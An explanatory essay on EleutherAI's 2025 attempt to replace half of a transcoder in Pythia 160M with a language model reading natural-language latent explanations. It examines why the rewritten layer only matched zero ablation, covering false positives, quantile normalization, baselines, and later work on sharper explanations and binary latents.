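# EleutherAI's attempt to rewrite part of a transformer in natural language

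## What would it mean to rewrite part of a language model in words?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Its most ambitious aim is to translate a network into a form people can read while preserving what it can do. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025), of the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, tried this on part of a small language model. They swapped one layer for a more readable substitute, then replaced the first half of that substitute with a second language model. They gave this second model one-sentence English descriptions of the substitute's units and used it to predict which ones should be active. The modified model predicted text about as badly as it did when they set the layer's output to zero.

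A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. For each token position, it carries a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) called the residual stream through a stack of blocks. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, or feedforward layer, which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The values between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

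Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the probability were always one in a hundred, the loss would be 4.6 nats. Researchers can also use loss to measure how much a component contributes, by replacing its output with the zero vector (zero ablation) and seeing how much the loss rises. A rewrite that preserves any of what the component does has to raise the loss by less than zero ablation does.

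### Latents in place of neurons

The obvious way to describe an MLP is one neuron at a time. For years, much of the field thought this was hopeless because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

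Researchers introduced the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the remedy. It is a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct the original vector as closely as it can. Only a few latents may be nonzero at once, in the hope that each will stand for something a person can recognise. A transcoder, which Dunefsky and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP in the running model.

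In its simplest form a transcoder computes

f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the MLP's input. The encoder is the inner part. It multiplies x by the matrix W₁ and adds a constant, and the TopK function keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. The decoder is the rest. Each column of W₂ belongs to one latent, and the output is b₂ plus the columns of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's activation.

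Suppose one latent is active on words for giving money back. In "The shop refunded her deposit", the encoder gives it an activation of 6.3 at "refunded" and zero everywhere else. The decoder then adds 6.3 times the latent's column to the output at that position, and later layers use the result. A fair explanation of the latent would be "verbs for returning money to the person who paid it". This explanation describes when the encoder activates the latent, but not what the decoder does with that activation.

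Paulo and Belrose took it as established that most neurons are polysemantic, but as of late 2026 this is in dispute. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In November, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported less encouraging results from 23 open models. Within a fixed allowance for extra loss, the smallest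 Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000.

The dispute matters less for the 2025 experiment than one might expect. Shone and Dunlap look mainly at what a neuron adds to the output. One of their example neurons adds the token "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to describe, but predicting when it fires still requires a sentence that covers both cases. The existing automated description of that neuron does not mention John.

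### Writing and scoring an explanation

Writing such sentences by hand for tens of thousands of latents is impractical. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts through the small model and, for each neuron, showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated it most strongly, from which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some text. In this method, called simulation scoring, an explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The scores were mostly low, and lower still for neurons deep in the network.

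*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to SAE latents and made it cheap, at about $200 per million explanations. Belrose co-wrote the paper, and the 2025 experiment uses its pipeline. The pipeline records a latent's activations over ten million tokens, then gives a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. The activating tokens are marked and their strengths listed, and the model has to find what the excerpts share. Some of the explanations are specific, such as "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue". Another, "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", would be hard to apply to anything.

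Paulo and colleagues preferred two tests for telling good explanations from bad ones, both at least five times cheaper than simulation. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a set of passages, then picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the model judges whether the highlighting is right. For the invented refund latent, it should reject a highlight on "shop". The pronoun explanation scored 0.90 on detection and 0.82 on fuzzing, while the one about sports and social groups scored 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. Random guessing would score about 0.5. When people rated a sample of explanations, their ratings agreed best with the fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

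Apart from price, Paulo and colleagues made the change because they wanted an explanation to work as a yes-or-no classifier. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of what there is to know about it is whether it is active at all. Simulation scoring usually concentrates on texts that activate the latent, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts, so it hardly tests whether an explanation also rules out the rest. In their comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive examples per latent, with the active ones drawn evenly from weak to strong.

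Such a classifier's sensitivity is the share of active cases that it predicts as active, and its specificity is the share of inactive cases that it predicts as inactive. Paulo and colleagues found that choosing which excerpts to write an explanation from involves a trade-off between the two. Explanations written from only the strongest activations are concise and specific, but they miss weaker activations. Explanations written from the whole range cover more activations but can become too broad to mean much.

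Some latents can't be explained simply by describing the texts that activate them. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description fits the texts that activate it, and its detection score is 0.6. Paulo and colleagues had some success explaining latents of this type by their effect on the output. Such explanations are useful for steering the model, but less useful for determining when a latent should be active.

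### From scores to substitution

The wish to use explanations inside the model, and not just score them, comes from an older idea in AI safety. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) described Olah's hopes for looking inside networks, as he understood them. Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. One hope was "microscope AI", in which people would train a network to predict data, never let it act, and study its insides for what it had learned about the world. They would then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Olah liked to contrast Google Translate with an interface that showed all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. He did not expect microscopes to compete well with AI agents and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before release. But he did think a network could be fully translated into code, in a sort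 of reverse compilation. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would still be faithful and readable.

Paulo and Belrose expect such a microscope's findings to be natural-language explanations. They also cite imitative generalisation, a proposal they credit to Barnes (2021), which would optimise a network and its human-readable annotations together, favouring combinations that people find plausible beforehand. Both schemes fail if the annotations are wrong. For example, a unit might be annotated "husky" when it actually responds to snow, because the huskies in the training photographs stood on snow. Anyone relying on that annotation would wrongly expect the unit to respond to a husky on grass.

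The encoder only determines which latents are active and how strongly, and each explanation describes when a latent is active. A competent reader with every explanation and the text so far should therefore be able to do the encoder's work. The experiment feeds the reader's answers to the decoder, and the model should then behave nearly as before. If this worked, one could do the same for the next MLP, and eventually for all of them. Even then, only the encoders would be in words, because the decoders would still be matrices and the attention layers would be unchanged.

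The idea of feeding simulated activations back into a network had a precedent. Bills and colleagues ran experiments with what they called ablation scoring, in which the simulator's predictions replace one neuron's true activations while the rest of the network runs as usual. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which amounts to

score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean)

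The change in output is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's, a measure of how far apart the two probability distributions are. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than a constant scores 0. Scoring this way took a lot of computation, so the OpenAI team relied mostly on correlation, which they found a reasonable proxy.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were less sure of the proxy. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they pointed out that few existing measures tested the model's behaviour under ablation or editing, which they considered critical for separating what a neuron encodes from what the network uses. Substitution has since worked fairly well for single neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) simulated neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from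 written descriptions. Where the neurons fire strongly, the simulations recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating them.

The 2025 transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at any token, so a reader replacing the whole encoder must go through 32,768 explanations at each token and reject all but about one in a thousand. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples doesn't reproduce this imbalance. A reader can do well on such a test despite occasional false alarms, but the same false alarm rate over a full layer can produce more false alarms than there are active latents.

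Detection also requires less precision than encoding about where a latent activates and how strongly. A passage about a refund counts as a hit wherever the refund is mentioned, but the encoder has to activate the latent at "refunded" and leave it inactive at "her". It also has to get the activation of 6.3 roughly right, because the decoder multiplies by it. If a second latent is active on loan repayments, each explanation may pass its own test against unrelated text, but a reader given both may still activate both latents at "refunded". Since TopK keeps a fixed number of latents, a wrong one can displace a correct one.

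The simulator also lacks the encoder's input, the residual stream, into which the earlier layers have already written what they gathered from the preceding text. It has only the text and the explanation. Paulo and colleagues noted in 2024 that explaining a latent by its inputs means approximating all the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard when the model is highly capable. In the 2025 experiment, however, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters stood in for half a layer of a much smaller model, with 160 million.

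## How was the layer rewritten, and how much did the model lose?

Paulo and Belrose worked on Pythia 160M, a small model from a family built for studying how language models develop. According to *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the model has 12 blocks and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Biderman's team trained it on about 300 billion tokens and published 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Paulo and Belrose chose to rewrite the MLP in the sixth block. In Pythia, a block's attention layer and MLP both read the same residual stream and run in parallel, so changing the MLP doesn't affect the attention layer in the same block.

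### The transcoder

They first trained a transcoder on 8 billion tokens to imitate this MLP. The transcoder's 32,768 latents come to about 43 for every number in the residual stream. Its formula has one more term than the simple version given earlier:

f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

The encoder (W₁, b₁ and TopK) and the decoder (W₂ and b₂) work as before, with k set to 32. The new term, W_skip · x, is called a skip connection. W_skip is a 768-by-768 matrix that maps the input to the output without going through any latent. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a companion paper to the rewriting experiment, introduced this design, called a skip transcoder. Some of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a single matrix can handle that part, leaving the latents free for the rest. In layer 6 of Pythia 160M, the transcoder explained 77.8% of the variance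 in the MLP's output without the skip connection and 86.5% with it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later released transcoders with and without the skip connection for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

No sentence describes W_skip, which stays a matrix in the rewritten model, as W₂ does. The explanations have to replace only W₁ and b₁, but W₁ alone holds about 25 million numbers, compared with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings in all of Pythia 160M.

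### From a rating to an activation

The automated pipeline described earlier supplied one short explanation per latent. The simulator, Llama 3 Instruct 8B, received an explanation and a piece of text with the last token marked, and rated how well that token fitted the explanation from 0 to 9. The instructions stated that most tokens should have no relation to the explanation, that low ratings should be more common than high ones, and that only an exact match deserved a 9. Some explanations came with a quality score between 0 and 1, so that the simulator could rate tokens more confidently when the explanation was good.

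A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so Paulo and Belrose could use the expected rating instead of the most likely one. Suppose that for the refund latent and the token "deposit", the simulator assigns a 90% probability to a rating of 0, 5% to 1, 3% to 4 and 2% to 9. The most likely rating is 0, but the expected rating is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.35. Expected ratings can therefore rank two texts that both have a most likely rating of 0.

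The expected ratings had to be converted into activations before the decoder could use them. Each latent's activations have their own scale and are exactly zero nearly everywhere, whereas expected ratings are almost never exactly zero. Paulo and Belrose corrected both mismatches with quantile normalization. For each latent, they ranked the predictions across all the prompts and replaced each one with the value at the same rank in the latent's true distribution, which they had measured by running the real encoder on ten million tokens.

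With 32 of 32,768 latents active at a time, an average latent is active on one token in 1,024, so it should be active about ten times over 10,000 prompts. Normalization gives nonzero values to the ten prompts with the highest expected ratings and sets the other 9,990 to zero. The top prompt gets roughly the 95th percentile of the latent's real nonzero activations, the next gets the 85th, and so on down to the 5th. Only the rank of the original rating affects the result. The procedure also limits false positives, which were common because the simulator's specificity was only about 80%.

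With 1,000 prompts, the same latent should be active about once, so normalization picks one prompt and gives it roughly the median nonzero activation. If activations fall at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the latent is inactive on all 1,000 prompts. The one nonzero value is then wrong, however good the explanation. If the latent is active on three prompts, at least two of those activations are set to zero. With 10,000 prompts, the true count still typically varies by about three either way, but the mismatch is proportionally smaller.

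Individual latents also differ widely from the average. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for the larger model Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of latents were active no more than 200 times in ten million tokens. Latents that rare would mostly be absent even from a sample of 10,000. Pythia's transcoder is smaller and may have fewer of them, but any it does have will also be mostly absent from such a sample.

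After normalization, prompts have an average of 32 nonzero latents, though a particular prompt may have many more or fewer. TopK removes any beyond 32 but cannot add latents when there are fewer. The decoder turns the remaining latents into a vector, which goes into the residual stream in place of the MLP's output, and the model then predicts the next token.

This procedure takes a great deal of compute. Rating 32,768 latents on 10,000 prompts requires about 327 million predictions, each from a model about fifty times the size of Pythia 160M. The simulator rates only the last token, so those predictions cover just one position per prompt. Applying the same procedure to every token of a 1,000-token article would take another 33 million predictions.

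The rewritten encoder also relies partly on statistics from the encoder it is meant to replace. The explanations determine which prompts rank highest for a latent, but the statistics determine how often the latent is active and how strongly.

### What happened to the loss

On a set of 1,000 prompts, the unmodified Pythia 160M had a loss of 3.19 ± 0.09 nats. Paulo and Belrose compared the modified versions with earlier checkpoints of the same model. With the transcoder in place and its real encoder running, the model did about as well as a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data, or roughly 75 billion tokens. A rewrite could not be expected to do better, since a perfect simulator would only reproduce the transcoder. When the simulator supplied all the latents, the model matched a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data, or 30 to 45 billion tokens. Its performance was close to that with the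 layer's output set to zero.

Paulo and Belrose also tried rewriting only some of the latents and leaving the rest to the real encoder. They began with the latents whose explanations had the best detection scores. When they picked the latents at random instead, the result was worse than zeroing. Without the normalization, they could not successfully replace even 20% of the latents.

Normalizing over 1,000 prompts gave a much higher loss than normalizing over 10,000, as the arithmetic above suggests. In another variant, Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the latents' true activations on the test prompts rather than to the ten-million-token distribution. This version did beat zeroing. They expect the two kinds of normalization to converge as the number of prompts grows, and they think the rewritten layer would then do better than no layer at all.

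That may well be right, but the variant doesn't establish it, because its normalization uses part of the answer. If a latent is never active on the test prompts, the normalization sets every prediction for it to zero, so the simulator cannot get it wrong. If the latent is active exactly three times, the simulator only has to find the right three prompts. With more prompts, both this advantage and the ordinary version's handicap shrink. The two results should meet somewhere between their present values, which could be above or below the zeroing baseline.

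Paulo and Belrose repeated the experiment with an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer, using 1,000 prompts, and got similar results. The smaller sample makes this weaker evidence, because normalization worked badly for the transcoder at that sample size.

EleutherAI's related project, *generating text using nl to simulate activations*, found much the same in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. In its preliminary experiments, replacing an SAE's whole encoder with a simulator "almost completely destroys" the model's performance. The project also tested how many of the right latents a simulator would need to find, by taking the true activations on 100 sequences of 64 tokens and leaving some out. Keeping only the strongest 20% or so of the active latents left the model's predictions about as close to the original as the full SAE did, at least to within an order of magnitude. When the latents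 were chosen at random, nearly all of them were needed. A simulator can therefore miss many weak latents with little effect on the predictions, but missing a few of the strongest can make them much worse. In some such cases, they diverged from the original by over 10 nats.

### Whether the rewritten layer beat zero

Paulo and Belrose describe the fully rewritten model's loss as "statistically similar" to that of zeroing in their abstract, but as slightly better in their introduction. Both descriptions can be right if the gap is small relative to the uncertainty. If each prompt gives one next-token loss, and these losses have a standard deviation of about 3 nats, the standard error would be about 0.09 nats over 1,000 prompts and 0.03 over 10,000. Differences between versions of the model should be more certain than this because every version is tested on the same prompts, but a small advantage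 would still be hard to establish.

The checkpoint comparison comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues wanted a more meaningful measure than the share of loss recovered relative to zero ablation. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on the older measure, yet the model's loss was what one would expect from a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. They objected that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. This objection applies directly to the SAE version of the rewriting experiment, where zeroing removes everything the earlier layers have written. Zeroing one MLP out of twelve does much less damage. If "similar results" means that the rewritten SAE was no better than zeroing the residual stream, it did very badly.

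Checkpoints are only a rough measure for a model as small as Pythia 160M, though. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on text from their training data and found that models of up to 410 million parameters get worse late in training. Between its best checkpoint and its last, Pythia 160M's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% to 73.4%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, rose from 30.5 to 33.4. An earlier checkpoint can therefore match the final model even with nothing replaced, so the transcoder may not account for all of the apparent drop to 25%. A checkpoint at 25% also differs from a model properly trained on a quarter of the data, because training normally ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, which the checkpoint has not yet had.

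The drop looks even smaller judging by the companion paper, where a transcoder of this size raised Pythia 160M's loss by 0.73%. The same percentage increase on the rewriting prompts would be about 0.02 nats, which is a tiny increase to equate with three quarters of the training data.

Zero is also an easy baseline to beat. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that zeroing a component does two kinds of damage. It removes the component's information about the input, and it gives later layers a value that may never have occurred in training, which can distort their outputs. To separate the two, they looked for the constant output that damages the model least. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people was given something. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did.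 This was one narrow task in another model, so the figure for Pythia's sixth MLP may differ. But if a good constant would clearly beat zero there too, a rewrite that only matches zero is worse than a fixed output that carries no information about the text.

It is also unclear what exactly Paulo and Belrose set to zero. They describe the baseline as replacing the sparse MLP's output with the zero vector, which taken literally removes the skip connection too. Switching off only the latents in a skip transcoder would leave W_skip · x + b₂. If the rewritten version kept the skip connection and the baseline did not, the rewritten version had the linear part of the MLP's work and still only matched the baseline, so the predicted latents were probably making the model worse. If both kept the skip connection, the result means only that the predicted latents made little or no difference. A run with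 all the latents off and the skip connection on would have shown directly whether the explanations helped.

On the usual tests, the explanations looked good. The companion paper scored transcoders and SAEs for the same model, with the same number of latents and the same 32 active at a time:

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation (correlation) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 86.4% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
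| SAE | 70.2% | 74.6% | 0.28 | 1.10% |

The detection and fuzzing scores are well above chance, so the transcoder's explanations contain information about when its latents are active, and more of it than the SAE's explanations do. But the conditions were easier than in the rewriting experiment. For each latent, the scorer received 50 texts that activated it and 50 that did not, and the simulation score used only activating texts. The scorer was also Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times the size of the simulator that replaced the encoder.

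## Why did the explanations fall short?

A simulator that stands in for the encoder has to find the active latents, reject the inactive ones and predict how strong each activation is. Paulo and Belrose blame the failure mainly on too many false positives. At any token, the transcoder has 32 active latents and 32,736 inactive ones. With a specificity of 99%, the simulator would wrongly activate about 327 latents, or about ten for every latent that is active. They observed a specificity of about 80%, which gives about 6,500 false positives per token. Reducing that number to 32 would take a specificity of 99.9%, and even then at least half of the latents predicted to be active would be wrong.

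TopK keeps only the 32 latents with the highest predicted strengths. Suppose the simulator finds 26 of the 32 active latents but rates them no higher than the 6,500 false positives. TopK would then keep a correct latent about once every eight tokens. The simulator's real ratings are more informative than that, but to fill most of the 32 places correctly, they would have to rank most of the active latents above nearly all of the false positives.

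### Why the scores looked good

Paulo and Belrose computed their detection scores on 100 active and 100 inactive examples per latent. With an explanation that gives 80% sensitivity and specificity on this test, the reader labels 80 active examples and 20 inactive ones as active, so four in five of its positive answers are right. If every explanation in the layer is equally good, the reader finds about 26 of the 32 active latents at a given token but also produces the 6,500 false positives, so only one in 250 of its positive answers is right.

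A balanced test is also insensitive to the improvement a rewrite needs most, which is fewer false positives. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the false positives but raises accuracy on the test by less than half a percentage point. With only 100 inactive examples, an explanation with 99% specificity has a 37% chance of producing no false positives, in which case the test cannot distinguish it from a perfect one.

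Random inactive examples are easy to reject, too. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent in the small model SmolLM2-135M whose explanation is about the verb "search" and its variants. The explanation had perfect detection and fuzzing scores, yet the latent stays inactive on several instances of these words in the same passages that activate it. Few random passages are about searching, so the scoring did not expose the problem. Quirke and her co-authors think that inactive examples chosen for their similarity to the active ones might have exposed it.

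In the Pythia experiment, latents with higher detection or fuzzing scores had higher sensitivity and specificity. The scores can therefore help rank explanations, but a high score doesn't mean an explanation is precise enough to replace part of an encoder.

### Fewer false positives, fewer true ones

Quantile normalization removes most of the false positives, but it also removes many correct predictions. For example, if a latent is active on 10 of 10,000 prompts and the simulator has 80% sensitivity and specificity, it predicts activity on 8 of those 10 prompts and on about 2,000 others. Normalization keeps only the ten highest-rated predictions, so a correct one has to rank above nearly all of the 2,000 wrong ones. If three of the ten are correct, the latent is wrongly active on seven prompts and wrongly inactive on seven more.

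In this example, specificity after normalization is 99.93%, above the 99.9% that seemed to be required. It would still be 99.9% if all ten predictions were wrong, and a simulator that picked 32 latents at random would have equally high specificity. High specificity is necessary but not sufficient. Once the number of active latents is about right, the result depends on how many of them are correct. Paulo and Belrose found that normalization significantly lowered sensitivity. They thought the simulator was not specific enough without normalization, but that normalizing left it too insensitive.

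### Three separate measurements in Gemma 2 9B

In its Gemma 2 9B project, EleutherAI also measured the three abilities separately. It used an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 50 of which are active at any token. Llama 3.1 8B read sequences of 32 tokens and predicted which latents were active at the last token. For each sequence, EleutherAI tested Llama on all the active latents and 1,000 random inactive ones. The averages below cover more than 1,000 sequences. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active latent ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

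| Simulator | Explanations written from | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Strongest activations | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B, finetuned | Strongest activations | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B | Whole range of activations | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Llama 70B | Whole range of activations | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B, shown detection scores | Whole range of activations | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B, shown fuzzing scores | Whole range of activations | 0.58 | 0.84 |

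Replacing the simulator with Llama 70B raised sensitivity by only 0.02. This supports Paulo and Belrose's view that the explanations lack detail, since a more capable model did little better with them. Giving the smaller model each explanation's score helped much more, perhaps because it could then rely more on the accurate explanations. Finetuning made the simulator more specific but less sensitive, which EleutherAI attributes partly to the large majority of latents being inactive.

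A sensitivity of 0.42 is less damaging than it sounds, because the simulator was better at finding strongly active latents, which matter most to the model's predictions. EleutherAI therefore thought the simulator might find enough of them for the model to produce coherent text. But when EleutherAI put the simulator's choices back into Gemma, it gave the correctly identified latents their true activations and left out all the false positives.

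Specificity was about 90%, better than in Pythia, but in an SAE of this size that still means about 13,000 false positives for 50 active latents. EleutherAI also tried requiring more confidence before counting a latent as active. With a threshold of 50%, the simulator predicted 9,000 active latents and found 40% of the truly active ones. With a threshold of 99.9%, it still predicted about 170 and found only 1% of the truly active ones. With a threshold strict enough to leave about 50 latents, usually none of them was correct.

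The AUC figures look much better than this because they measure the ranking as a whole. With an AUC of 0.84, an active latent has on average 16% of the inactive ones ranked above it, or about 21,000 latents in this SAE.

A false positive might do little harm if its decoder column closely resembled that of a latent that should have been active. To check for such near misses, EleutherAI paired the predicted latents with the true ones to maximize the average similarity of their decoder columns. That average was no higher than expected from the share of exact hits, which suggests that most errors were not near misses. This evidence is weak because the simulator could choose from fewer than 1% of the inactive latents, so its options usually didn't include the ones most similar to an active latent.

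EleutherAI tested predictions of activation strength only on latents that were truly active, which made the task easier. The simulator rated each latent from 0 to 9, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with the true activations. Explanations written from the strongest activations had a slightly higher correlation of 0.21, which still accounts for only about 4% of the variation. These explanations had been worse for finding active latents. Some latents generally have larger activations than others, so EleutherAI also compared the ratings with each activation's rank among the same latent's activations. Those correlations were only about 0.1.

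The companion paper's simulation correlation of 0.47 for Pythia's skip transcoder is much higher, but it covers all the tokens in a passage, most of which leave the latent inactive. A simulator can get much of that score by identifying which tokens activate the latent. If the ratings in the rewriting experiment were as uninformative as those for Gemma, the correctly chosen latents received activations of plausible size that had little to do with the current token.

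### More specific explanations

Paulo and Belrose suggest writing explanations from contrast pairs, meaning pairs of very similar latents. An explainer that saw texts for both the refund latent and the loan repayment latent would have to distinguish the two. It might write "returning a customer's money, but not repaying a loan", and the simulator could then reject the refund latent in a text about mortgages. Paulo and Belrose think this could also improve sensitivity but did not test it. Contrast pairs would help most if many of the errors were near misses, which EleutherAI's test was poorly suited to detecting.

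Later work has tried to sharpen explanations by testing them on the model. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read the ten texts that most strongly activated a latent and propose four explanations. For each explanation, GPT-5 wrote a text that should activate the latent, and the system measured the latent's activation on it. Based on the result, GPT-5 accepted, rejected or revised the explanation, or tried another text.

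Some of the revisions are the kind a rewrite needs. Neuronpedia, a public platform for automated explanations, describes one latent in Qwen3-4B as active on English negative contractions with "n't". In the tests, the latent did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the revised explanation covers only "can't". In Gemma 2 2B, the tests showed that a latent for locks in multithreaded code does not activate on door locks.

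Han and colleagues compared their explanations with Neuronpedia's on ten latents from each of four layers in three models. They had an LLM write new texts from each explanation and counted how many activated the latent to at least half its maximum in the original ten examples. Averaged over the twelve layers, the success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.59. They also ran a simulator on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations. The average correlation between simulated and true activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

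The success rate partly reflects false positives, since it falls when texts that fit an explanation don't activate the latent. But a model wrote these texts to be clear examples, whereas a simulator must handle ordinary text that may fit an explanation only loosely. The measure also doesn't penalise omissions. If the "can't" latent were also active on "cannot", the revised explanation could leave that out and still get a perfect success rate. The number of tokens required is another obstacle. Han and colleagues report about 26,500 tokens per turn, so one turn for every latent in Pythia's transcoder would take nearly 900 million.

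He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAEExplainer*, 2026) used similar feedback to train the explainer itself. Their explainer takes a latent's decoder column, inserted into its residual stream, and writes a sentence describing the latent without seeing any example texts. They first trained it on Neuronpedia's explanations, then had it write six explanations for each latent. Another model wrote four texts from each explanation, and they scored the explanation by the latent's highest activation on those texts. They trained the explainer to prefer the best explanation over one with a clearly lower score, then repeated the process. An explainer for transcoder latents might need a different input, because their decoder columns represent what the latents add to the MLP's output rather than what activates them.

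On 300 held-out latents in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, 58.4% of the texts written from the new explanations activated the latent to at least half its recorded maximum, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 55.7% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second test compared five texts written to activate a latent with five neutral texts. The written texts activated the latent more, on average, for 68% of latents with the new explanations and 49% with the default ones. The average gap in activation between the two sets of texts was 7.18 with the new explanations, up from 4.54 with the default ones. Despite these improvements, almost a third of the new explanations failed the second test, which is far easier than picking 32 latents out of 32,768.

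The team also measured how often very different latents receive similar explanations. Among 2,000 latents from the same layer, they took the 10% of pairs whose decoder columns were least alike and calculated what share of them were also in the top 10% for similarity between explanations. That share would be about 10% if the explanations had nothing to do with the latents. It was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default explanations, 6.66% for Claude's and 3.74% for the new ones.

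This measure covers only dissimilar latents, but contrast pairs are meant for similar ones. In an example from He and colleagues, the explainer describes one of two closely related latents as active on "has" and the other as active on forms of "have", particularly "have" and "had". A simulator given "has" could reasonably activate both. The team counts the resemblance between the explanations in the explainer's favour because the latents are similar, but it is a problem for a rewrite.

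Rewarding high activations also favours narrow explanations. One new explanation is about film titles containing the word "Hates". A text written from it activated the latent at 12.44, while the highest value in Neuronpedia's records was 2.97. The explanation evidently helps produce strong activations, but this result doesn't show how well it covers weaker ones. He et al. found a related problem when they scored more candidates per latent. The new texts activated the latents more reliably, but the explanations became less accurate about the latents' effects on the model's output.

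Neither team reports replacing an encoder with its explanations and measuring the model's loss. Their results make it likely that a simulator would do better with these explanations than with the 2025 ones, but the teams don't report the number of false positives across a full layer.

### Latents that are only on or off

If explanations can't predict strength, one could also design latents that have none. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose tried this with binary SAEs and transcoders, in which every latent that TopK keeps gets an activation of exactly 1:

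f(x) = W₂ · Binarise(TopK(W₁x + b₁)) + W_skip · x + b₂

With binary latents, the decoder adds either a latent's whole column or nothing, so a simulator would only need to predict whether the latent is on. The researchers hoped this would also make the latents easier to explain, since many ordinary latents make sense only when strongly active. For example, one latent in SmolLM2-135M activates on documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range, but below that it activates on a wide variety of text unrelated to code.

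In SmolLM2-135M, binary latents scored at least as well as ordinary ones on fuzzing in every layer tested, but binary transcoders raised the model's loss more than ordinary transcoders did. The fuzzing advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it is active. In the layer they examined, the most frequent binary latent is active on over half of all tokens and has no discernible meaning, while no ordinary latent is active on more than 10%. They suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. If so, some of the mixing of unrelated meanings may be impossible to remove.

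The weighted result matters more for a rewrite, because a badly explained latent that is active on half of all tokens can cause an error at almost any position. Binary latents don't solve the problem of false positives, because each false positive would add a full column to the output, whereas one in an ordinary transcoder can be weak.

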